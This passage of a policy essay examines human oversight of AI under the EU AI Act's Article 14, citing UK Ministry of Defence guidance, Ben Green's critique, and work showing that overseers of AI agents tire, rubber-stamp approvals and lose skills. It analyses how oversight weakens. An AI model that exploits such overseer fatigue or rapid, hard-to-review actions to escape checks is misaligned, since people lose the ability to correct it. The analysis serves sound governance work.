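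The UK's Ministry of Defence has tried to match how deeply a person must understand an AI system to their role. Its 2022 policy on AI, reproduced in the training card *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, states that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The level required depends on what a person needs to know to act ethically in their role, which may include the system's purpose, when not to use it, and how it can fail. The ministry accepts that some models are hard to explain, but wants to be able to audit either the system or its outputs to the satisfaction of whoever is formally accountable. Evidence about a system's behaviour can therefore substitute for an explanation of its internals.

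A companion card, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, sets out what each role needs to understand. Operators need practical knowledge of how a system behaves, where its limits are and how it fails. Decision-makers above them need a broader grasp of capabilities, strategic risks and ethical implications. Developers need the full technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the history of its data. These needs are very close to operational, functional and design understanding, although the card doesn't use those terms. The card has only one line on supervisors, who need "a broader view of system performance and risk".

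The cards, produced with the ministry's research laboratory, are a discussion aid for project teams and have no legal force. They define appropriate understanding as the minimum each group needs for safe and ethical engagement, which is reasonable but leaves open how to establish that minimum. One way is to use what-if questions. A project team could list the situations an operator is likely to meet and check whether the operator can say what the system will do in each. The EU could use the same method for Article 14.

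### Whether people can do what the rules require

A more basic criticism is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such rules require. Ben Green reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Green also concluded that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to the people overseeing them. Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

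The AI Act requires providers to document an assessment of the oversight measures a system needs. But nothing in Article 14 expressly requires them to test whether real overseers, under normal time pressure, catch the system's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective. The same problem arises in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, which already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

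AI agents make the criticism harder to answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can do it at each decision. A person who approves an agent's actions has to judge every step as an expert would, foresee side effects and keep track of a long plan, all while doing their own work. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan describes.

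Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseers get worse at their job, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. This extends Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and they describe some of that evidence as early. But the claim that people cannot keep up doesn't depend on any loss of skill, since an expert whose skills were intact would also struggle to review the 1,880 actions of Mythos 5's run.

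They recommend that developers build pauses into agents and design displays that help a person catch up on what the agent is doing. Deployers, they suggest, should rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and have them keep using their professional skills. Article 14 allows both measures that the provider builds in and measures that the deployer carries out. A standard could make some of them compulsory.

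### Dividing the work

One reply to these criticisms is that no single person needs all the abilities. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as an activity that organisations can distribute. An operator might watch individual outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. A compliance officer could check that the operators and developers are communicating. The Act seems to permit this, since it refers to overseers in the plural and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but it doesn't specify which overseers must have which ability.

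In one case the Act requires more than one person. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate. Both people do the same check, so the benefit of having two depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm 4 per cent. If half of each person's errors come from lookalikes who fool them both, they will both confirm about 11 per cent.

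Dividing understanding among people with different knowledge better answers the objection that nobody knows enough. In the recruitment example, the recruiter can notice an odd ranking, an analyst can find the pattern over several rounds, and an engineer can trace it to the prompt. Each needs to understand much less than the whole, as long as reports reach the right person. The duty to inform providers of risks creates one route for these reports, but a company that has become its own provider must create one internally.

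Dividing the knowledge among specialists is a weaker answer to the objection about time. An engineer can study a pattern of bad rankings for a week, but the person approving an agent's next action can't wait that long. For fast systems, somebody has to use the specialists' knowledge to set limits and automatic stops before the work begins, and Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some situations. The Act's duty to suspend a risky system is of little use in these cases unless somebody recognises the risk in time.
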